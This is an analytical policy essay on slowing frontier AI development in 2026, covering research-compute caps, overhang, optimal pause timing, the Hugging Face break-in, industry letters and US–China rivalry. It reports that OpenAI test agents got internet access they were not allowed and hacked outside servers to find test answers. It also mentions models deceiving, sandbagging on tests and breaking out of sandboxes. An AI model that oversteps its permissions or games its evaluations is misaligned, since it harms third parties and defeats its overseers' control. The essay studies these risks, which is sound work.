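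Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, look at growth in compute instead of a single cut. They measure AI by its time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, a company uses compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms:

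growth of time horizon = *c* × growth of compute

Here *c* is a constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The doubling time becomes 14 months, and a sixteenfold increase takes 56 months instead of 28.

They checked part of this on two families of open models, each with several sizes trained the same way. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. They estimated that this slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time by four years, from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years.

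These dates depend on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute is the only limit on research. That assumption rules out an explosion driven by AI's own labour, and it now looks doubtful because Amodei believes such labour is the main cause of the acceleration since the summer. Still, their model shows how two kinds of cap differ. A cap set as a share of compute cuts research once, and research then grows again with the company's stock of chips, so the delay is roughly the time research compute takes to return to its old level. A cap fixed at an absolute amount, such as Westover's proposal of at most 10% of the end-of-2026 level, stops that growth, so the delay gets longer every year.

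### The overhang objection

Time gained early can also be lost later because of an overhang. When a rule ends, developers can use the chips and algorithms that improved while it was in force, and may catch up quickly.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a 2026 essay, explains why this matters by describing a "critical window", the range of capability in which AI is advanced enough for safety work to be most productive but not yet very dangerous. Suppose AI climbs one step a month and the critical window runs from step 6 to step 12. Without a pause, developers spend six months in it. Now suppose they pause for the first six months and then climb two steps a month until they catch up. They reach step 6 in month 9 and step 12 in month 12, so the pause has halved their time in the window.

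That example assumes they catch up completely. If they couldn't catch up at all, they would reach the window six months later but still spend only six months in it. To get more time there, they would have to slow down inside the window, where half speed would give them a year. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position, and prefers to think of pacing as "flattening the curve".

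But the objection doesn't apply to every restriction. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if developers suddenly escape the limit and can then catch up with where they would otherwise have been.

A limit could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a foreign rival. Catching up afterwards would be harder than it sounds, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next larger one. They also attract much of their revenue, investment and staff by making progress, so a developer that had made none for two years would have less of all three.

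A cap on a company's share of research compute is fairly exposed to this problem. The company would still own all its chips, and if the cap ended, it could move them from serving customers back to research. Going from 15% to 66% would multiply its research compute by more than four almost immediately. A waiting period would cause a much smaller jump when it ended, since the company would gain only immediate use of its latest model. A rule that made compute scarcer or more expensive would leave no idle chips to release.

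Governments can reduce the danger by raising a limit gradually instead of ending it on a fixed date. A tax has some of this effect automatically, because companies become willing to pay more as research becomes more valuable. The growth of an overhang may also slow under a long restriction. If slower progress reduced demand for chips, manufacturers would build fewer and learn less about making better ones. When companies are already short of compute, as they are now, there may also be few spare chips to stockpile.

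Supporters of an indefinite halt answer that a proper halt would also stop research into better algorithms and would end only when people agreed that it was safe to resume. That would deal with much of the overhang, but only as long as the halt held, and any overhang that still built up would make breaking the halt more rewarding. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could last long enough for countries to build up a lot of compute that they weren't using to advance AI. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep countries from breaking the agreement and using those chips to race.

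### Slowing early or slowing late

A slowdown that starts only when AI reaches the critical window would be hard to time, because nobody knows where the window begins, and people may be unable to tell even when they are in it. Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted to save a pause for that point, which seems sensible if time is most valuable then.

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons to begin sooner. A government that has already imposed a mild limit can tighten it more easily than it could introduce a severe one. Starting early also gives its auditors time to make mistakes while the consequences are small. A government that plans to act later could change its mind, or companies might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that AI had automated coding.

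Slowing early also uses up some of a country's lead over its rivals, which the country might need later. Losing some of that lead matters less if thieves can steal the leading models anyway. A company that pauses its capabilities research and improves its security might end up with a larger lead over foreign rivals when it matters.

The group's call to try a milder limit right away is a reasonable response to the uncertainty. Such a limit builds little overhang, and regulators can learn from it how to run a stricter one. The trial would backfire if people took its small effect as proof that slowing down is pointless.

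### Bostrom's case for hurrying first and pausing later

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed the technological completion conjecture, would put nearly all the delay at the end. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what timing would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness.

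Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years works out to 42 years on average.

That compares launching now with never launching. People might do better to wait while research lowers the risk, but some of them die every year that they wait. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is:

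*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if people launch today. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. The rate *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that research removes each year. Launching at once is best when the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

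If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about 7.3 years, after which the launch would still carry a nearly 10% chance of killing everyone. If research removes 90% a year, the wait is about 1.7 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it removes just 2% a year, the formula gives no wait, because the lives lost in waiting would outweigh the small gain in safety.

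Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, safety improves very rapidly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, moderately for several more years, and very slowly after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan is often to pause for between a few months and a few years at the start of this period, and it can even be worth speeding up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

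This makes the case for slowing late precise, but it depends heavily on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes and does not measure. It also treats the launch as the moment of danger, whereas in 2026 models broke into outside computer systems while companies were still testing them. A more capable system might do damage during the pause meant for studying it.

The acceptable risk is so high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, with no better quality of life, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Counting future generations changes the answer even more. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that a very long delay could be justified for their sake if it made extinction less likely. He doesn't claim that the new analysis supports any particular policy by itself, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

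### Whether a year or two would be enough

Amodei also thinks extra time is more useful once researchers have powerful models to study. Working on AI safety with 2023's models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. This is why he expects so much from an extra year or two of alignment work.

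By Lifland's estimate, a law that contained only the waiting period Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days, would provide less than half of that year before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei's full plan might still provide the whole year, because he would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially and wants other limits as well.

Lifland objects that even two years would be far too short. In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he said little about agreements with other countries. Lifland reads this as suggesting that America could reduce the risks that far mostly alone. The AI Futures Project thinks doing so would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead allows, and would therefore require an international agreement. Larsen and Dean accept that the year gained from their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent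 an AI takeover, and they want people to use that year to set up something more durable.

The two sides have partly different targets. Cutting the chance of extinction from 40% to 10% would be a large reduction, but Scher and colleagues call even 10% unacceptable. Amodei's claim that a year or two would help a great deal is therefore easier to believe than the claim that it would make the risk very small. Making the risk very small would require something like Bostrom's windfall, with AI doing years of safety research in months and people able to trust the results. Nobody has shown that this will happen, and a slowdown plan that works only if it does would be unwise.

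### How to tell whether the time was well used

A slowdown could fail without anyone noticing, because companies could spend a year on safety research and learn nothing that applies to the next generation of models. Governments would first need to check whether they had gained any time. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking the capability of companies' unreleased models with a standard index that includes some private tests. If capability kept rising at its old rate, the slowdown rule would have failed even if everyone had obeyed it. Testers would also have to check that companies weren't training their models to do badly on the tests on purpose.

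It is harder to measure whether the extra time made AI safer. One good sign would be that new models deceived their users or broke out of test environments less often than older models of similar capability. The tests would have to be new to the developers, because a company can train a model to pass a familiar test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. It would be even more convincing if researchers correctly predicted how the next, stronger model would fail. Their success would show that lessons from one generation of models carry over to the next, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

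Passing safety tests is weak evidence by itself that a system is safe. In one of Bostrom's simulations, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing five independent tests in a row. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useful only if failing one can stop a launch. It would be good evidence of this if a company had held back a profitable model because it failed a test.

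Some of the gains would be easier to see. By the end of the year, professional attackers hired to try should find it much harder to steal a model, and auditors should have caught deliberate attempts to misreport compute. If the year was meant to allow time for a treaty, the two countries should have inspection methods that both have tried.

Anthropic's six-week delay will be an early, much smaller test. Moving staff into safety work shows effort but not results. The company could publish the standards that its next model must meet before pretraining starts in January, then let its embedded evaluators report whether the standards were met or time ran out first.

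## Whether recognising the danger has changed what companies and governments do

According to Amodei, no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay. If so, the company held back because it expected danger, as supporters of shared awareness hope everyone will. A larger test of their idea began in April 2026, when AI companies started disclosing a series of alarming facts about their own models. By the autumn, no executive or senior official could plausibly claim to have had no warning.

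### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. The company contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI described it as an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

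OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could attack computer systems, for which the company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or any way to contact one another, but they gained both and then went looking for the test's answers on other companies' computers. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. It did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer and wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

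The direct damage was modest. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own network. The company had missed several chances to stop them. In May, one of its teams had noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue.

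For people who want others to recognise the danger, the break-in was a nearly ideal warning shot, an alarming incident short of catastrophe that shows a danger to many people at once. The victim was a separate company that discovered the break-in itself, so nobody could say it was staged in a laboratory. No criminal or foreign spy had told the models to do it. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests, which made it harder to blame one careless developer.

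OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and so did the legislators behind several state AI laws, in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But they didn't all draw the same lesson. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI also argued that models this good at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Someone who accepts these arguments could reasonably want more powerful AI sooner.

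### A letter asking for brakes

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

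The letter therefore asked for the ability to slow or stop AI development, without asking anyone to do so now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". The 2023 letter had demanded an immediate pause. It drew far more signatures, but mostly from people outside these companies, while the new letter came from people building the models.

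The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists senior signatories, including Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that evening, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A week later, the total had passed 1,300.

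The signatories are still a small minority of the workforce. One count based on LinkedIn staff numbers put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Hardly anyone from xAI, Musk's AI company, signed. The 96% who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since some may have kept quiet out of caution or not heard about the letter before the count.

The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, mainly wanted to build shared awareness that coordination is necessary, and hoped the companies would design the mechanisms for it themselves before the government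 stepped in.

Soares, who wants a complete halt, thought the letter far too gentle. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would close immediately if its engineers disagreed like that. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought it needed to be vague to get so many people to sign. He was probably right, but the vagueness was a serious weakness because a politician could endorse every word without restricting anything.

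It is hard to say how much the break-in influenced the letter. In June, Anthropic had already revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and called for a way to coordinate a global pause. The break-in does seem to have affected Altman, who had generally wanted AI development to go faster. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

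### What the White House did with the alarm

When Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The four competitors had now publicly accepted the general idea but hadn't agreed on terms. Amodei wanted to start slowing down immediately, whereas OpenAI, in endorsing the July letter, had said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". None of them said how much progress would be too much, or who would decide.

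On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he invited AI companies to lunch, and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The Accord is one page long. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and promised to try to stop their AI from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the Accord also calls for oversight by independent boards and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called the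 pact "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legal obligations. None of these terms limits how fast anyone develops AI.

Both sides of the argument over regulation could cite the Accord as support. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled. Trump spent part of the day promoting new data centres and ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

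Trump's tone did soften. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). This is a real change of opinion, since he had called the danger a hoax two months earlier, but he hasn't turned it into a binding rule for companies.

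### Words, conduct and rules

People who say that 2026 changed everything and people who say it changed nothing are often looking at different kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Examples from 2026 | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The July letter, executives' support for pacing, Trump's tolerance of some guardrails | None directly |
| Voluntary conduct | Pauses in training, OpenAI's delay of its Astra model, embedded evaluators, the promises in the Accord | Delays of weeks |
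| Binding rules | Federal restrictions on three models, state laws on safety and incident reporting | Little, because they mostly cover release and disclosure |

Public statements have changed the most. In 2023 the heads of these companies signed a statement that AI might cause extinction, but they did not sign a letter asking them to pause. Now several of them say publicly that development may have to slow down. Voluntary conduct has changed too, since the pauses described above delayed the companies' work. The break-in clearly caused some of this change, because OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs.

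The federal government did restrict some models, but the break-in can't have been the reason. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described both episodes as improvised regulation five days before OpenAI's admission. Officials were worried about what people might do with these models' hacking abilities, so they limited sales of the models but didn't stop the companies from training better ones.

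After the break-in, politicians mostly asked for rules or investigated. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states told it to preserve documents. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the incidents showed the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). California's bill for a speed limit would be a much bigger change, but it has not become law.

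### Why the companies say they are worried

A company might warn about AI because it believes the danger is real, because the warning is good for business, or because it fears that the government will otherwise do something worse.

There is fairly strong evidence that many of the employees are sincere. They usually own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money. Nearly a quarter of those on the first day's list signed anonymously, which makes it unlikely that they did so to look virtuous. Their published comments also contradict one another in ways that a public relations department would probably have removed.

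The commercial explanation is more persuasive about the companies than about their staff. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of the letter complained of regulatory capture and objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could, in theory, stop themselves. A slowdown that applied to everyone would suit whoever was ahead, and Anthropic, which had the strongest models, supplied nearly half the signatures. xAI was behind, so its absence from the letter also fits this explanation. But Meta was behind too, and a substantial number of its employees signed, including its chief scientist.

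Warnings can also advertise a product, since a technology that might end the world must be very powerful. Basu noted that on the day of the Accord, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's shares set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose risks to investors, so the warning isn't evidence of marketing, but it does show how easily a company can state the danger and keep growing. OpenAI's record is worse. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models started hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, the executives had the information they needed and didn't act on it until the harm was public.

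Fear of harsher rules explains the Accord better than it explains the letter. By late September the companies had already seen the government take models off the market with little explanation, state prosecutors were asking questions, and midterm elections were five weeks away. A page of voluntary promises was an easy way to look responsible. But the letter invited the government to build tools that could later restrain the people who signed it, which people trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

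The motives are mixed, and they vary between people and between documents. They also matter less than people tend to think. A cap on research compute would restrain a cynical company as well as a sincere one if auditors checked it. Motives matter most where the public has to rely on a promise, as it does with the Accord.

### What the public wants

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the break-in, the letter and the executives' warnings. In February 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the share at 63%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) put it at 64% in late September, after those events. The two polls offered slightly different answer options, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the summer changed many minds.

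Public demand for AI regulation may have grown slightly. In October, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a Democratic-leaning project, but 61% of the Republicans it polled also wanted more regulation.

Fewer people want AI development slowed than complain about its speed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 55% thought slowing it would be good, and according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow it but not stop it. Future of Life Institute (2025) found more support for a pause until AI is proven safe, but the group campaigns for such a ban, and "until it is safe" is an easy condition to agree with.

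Politicians can ignore these majorities because few people base their vote on AI. Navigator's respondents cared more about inflation and the economy. In Labow's poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet 39% trusted neither party to do better. Either party could take up the issue, but some of the loudest opposition is about jobs and data centres, and a politician could satisfy it without making the most advanced models any safer.

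### When a little awareness is worse than none

A government that only partly recognises the danger could behave worse than one that doesn't recognise it at all. Suppose officials learn that AI could decide wars, but don't yet believe that it could escape its makers' control. They would fear China getting it first, and would race harder than they did when they thought AI was unimportant. If they later came to see the system itself as the threat, they might restrain it.

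The crucial step is securitisation, which means framing an issue as one of national survival. A government that believes its survival is at stake will override objections that would normally stop it, as the United States did with civil liberties after the attacks of September 2001. How much room this leaves for slowing AI depends on how the slowdown would come about, and there are three main routes:

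1. The public turns against AI for ordinary reasons, such as lost jobs, fraud or harm to children, and politicians respond with rules that get in the companies' way. Few people need to fear extinction, but the rules may restrict what companies sell more than what they develop.
2. Leaders come to believe that AI itself could destroy humanity, perhaps after a warning shot or a persuasive demonstration. They then consider things that had seemed absurd, such as a treaty with China.
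3. Security officials take superintelligence so seriously as a weapon that they conclude nobody can safely build it, their own country included. Katzke and Futerman tried to persuade them of this in *The Manhattan Trap*.

Securitisation tends to block the first route, because a government fighting for survival won't stop to protect truck drivers' jobs. It also makes the second harder by treating a foreign enemy as the threat instead of the machine, as Aschenbrenner does. The third route stays open, but it fails if officials think they can protect their data centres from attack, or suspect that China has hidden some of its own. The Baruch Plan failed although both sides understood what the atomic bomb could do.

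If the hypothesis is right, warning officials in Washington is a gamble. It makes sense if they are likely to go as far as fearing the technology itself, or if the slowdown possible without their help would be too weak anyway.

A warning shot can push a government past the dangerous middle, but only if it shows that the AI is the problem. If people blame terrorists, China or sloppy engineering instead, they will want to beat the terrorists or China, or hire better engineers. The warning shot also has to make catastrophe feel real, even if it is poor evidence that catastrophe is likely. Nuclear accidents, for example, turned people against nuclear power out of proportion to the harm they did. People who favour restraint also need to have explained the danger beforehand, because others will offer their own explanations within days.

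The break-in at Hugging Face fit the first and last of these well, since it had no human villain and the July letter was ready within a week. But people could blame sloppy engineering, and OpenAI partly did so by promising stronger barriers and closer monitoring, with slower progress only "when needed". The Accord similarly treats hacking as a fault that a company can fix. The incident was weakest at making catastrophe feel real, because nobody died and most people have never used Hugging Face.

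The American government's behaviour fits the hypothesis only in part. When officials learned what the new models could do to computer networks, they held the models back, which one wouldn't expect from a government in a headlong race. However, they used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). That same week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused to cooperate with China, America's main rival, on AI safety.

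None of this proves that awareness of the danger made the race worse, because Trump wanted to beat China long before anyone broke into Hugging Face. The public also puts controlling AI ahead of competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults told the Associated Press's pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but fewer than half said the same about competing with China. When Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, asked voters to choose between care and speed, only two in ten chose speed to stay ahead of countries like China. The first route to slowing AI, ordinary public discontent, therefore still looks possible.

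The hypothesis is also hard to test because "awareness" covers both AI's power and its dangers, and a government can know a great deal about the first and very little about the second. Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave America far behind China sounds like that of a leader who is thinking only about the rival, though a leader who fully understood the danger might also set it in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if the other side cooperates too.

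## Whether one country's caution survives rivalry with another

Trump explained that condition by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026), in September he ruled out a slowdown because it would let China catch up quickly.

Suppose AI will soon let its owner overpower every other country. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, China gets that AI first. China's government could use it to control its people more closely than any government ever has, and then extend that control abroad. The world wouldn't be any safer from AI escaping human control, because a less careful developer would run the same risk. And once AI does most AI research, a one-month lead could grow into a one-year lead, so a country that fell behind then might never catch up.

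*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) breaks this argument into four assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking, is feasible soon. The second is that a country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the rest of the world. The third is that every country's security depends on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some rival is already racing for it, or soon will be.

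They illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both sides race and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the score for both sides racing to 1, because haste makes several separate catastrophes more likely, including a preventive war, and getting AI to obey its makers would prevent only one of these catastrophes. They also lower the score for racing alone to 3, because being first might not bring domination.

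These changes achieve less than they seem to. If the rival holds back, a country now does equally well whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country still does better by racing too (1 against 0), so racing never leaves it worse off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for not racing therefore depends on the extra benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research. They also decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, but this is the case that worries people most. How much it should worry them depends on how long the United States could develop AI slowly before China caught up.

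### How far ahead the United States is

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, as Chinese developers struggled with export controls and a crackdown on copying American models.

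These estimates don't all measure the same thing. A 3% gap in test scores could take a few weeks to close or a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Comparisons of public models also miss any models that companies haven't released. Now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, China could seem to be catching up when it isn't.

An American slowdown would also change the gap with China. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into two parts. One comes from its own chips, data and researchers. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, spying, help from American models and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If American progress slowed, China would have less to copy, so the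 second part would grow more slowly too.

This is why the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, although it is only four to eight months behind. Taking the middle of that range, China would need 12 months to cover what America covers in six, so by itself it would move at half America's present speed. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last at that speed, and at a faster one:

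| American progress | Time for China to catch up at half America's old speed | At three quarters of America's old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 months | 8 months |
| Slowed to a quarter | 24 months | 12 months |
| Slowed to half | Never | 24 months |

This arithmetic assumes constant speeds, but real speeds would change as AI took over more of the research. The last column is probably the better guide to a partial slowdown, since China could still copy what America kept producing. It would also be the better guide if Chinese developers depend on America less than the AI Futures Project thinks. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency.

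Even so, a moderate slowdown looks feasible. The 15% cap on research compute described earlier would roughly halve the speed of American progress. China would then need about two years to catch up, and by that time the cap would have delayed American progress by about one year. If the United States has to act alone, the objection is strong against the many years of restraint that supporters of a halt want, but much weaker against a slowdown that delays progress by a year or less.

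The United States could also speed up again if China got too close. The overhang that makes a cap on research compute risky would help, because companies could move their chips back to research almost immediately. But the government would have to notice China's progress in time, and China's best models might be secret.

Catching up with the United States is also different from dominating it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination might require a lead of fifteen steps in capability rather than one. If so, neither China nor the United States would gain much from being a few months ahead. A sharp acceleration in AI-driven research could produce fifteen steps very quickly, but it would also make it more likely that neither government stayed in control of the result.

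### Why weak security shrinks any lead

A thief who copies a model's weights immediately gets the benefit of months of research, but still needs enough chips and skilled people to use the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally place AI companies at level two or three, and they are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. Racing therefore gains the United States less than it appears to, and slowing down to improve security could lengthen its lead.

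Better security for model weights wouldn't prevent distillation, because a paying customer can train a copy on the model's outputs. Rules that reserve most of a company's compute for customers slow its research, but they also encourage it to sell its best models as widely as possible, which gives copiers more access. Such rules would work better alongside checks on buyers and monitoring for accounts that ask huge numbers of systematic questions. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it probably matters a lot and is easier to fix than most of the other leaks.

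### What China has said and done

The Chinese government described the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would serve nobody's interests. Amodei had made this response easy, since his essay also warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". If an American executive asks in the same month for a slowdown, a lasting American lead and fewer chips for China, Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that he mainly wants to slow China.

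Asia Times (2026) reported before the leaders' summit in September that Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious of Washington's motives. They thought the Trump administration wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Scholars have been more hopeful. After the two leaders met in Beijing in May, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. President Xi Jinping said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but none of these statements included an offer to slow down.

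They also do not show that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. This is good evidence against treating a Chinese race as certain, but it mostly concerns public behaviour, which would look much the same if China planned to catch up first and decide later.

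The US and Chinese governments have agreed on narrower measures, a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They announced both within a week of 20 September, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the channel to the nuclear hotline.

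A hotline could be very useful in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without human orders, Chinese officials would probably suspect an American attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation if the officials believed it. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would answer the calls or what would happen after an alert.

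On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

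The two countries can evidently cooperate on accidents and weapons while competing over the technology itself. This is better than no contact, and officials who have handled a few incidents together might trust each other more in harder talks. But either government could use a hotline faithfully without slowing its AI research.

### Lengthening the lead with export controls

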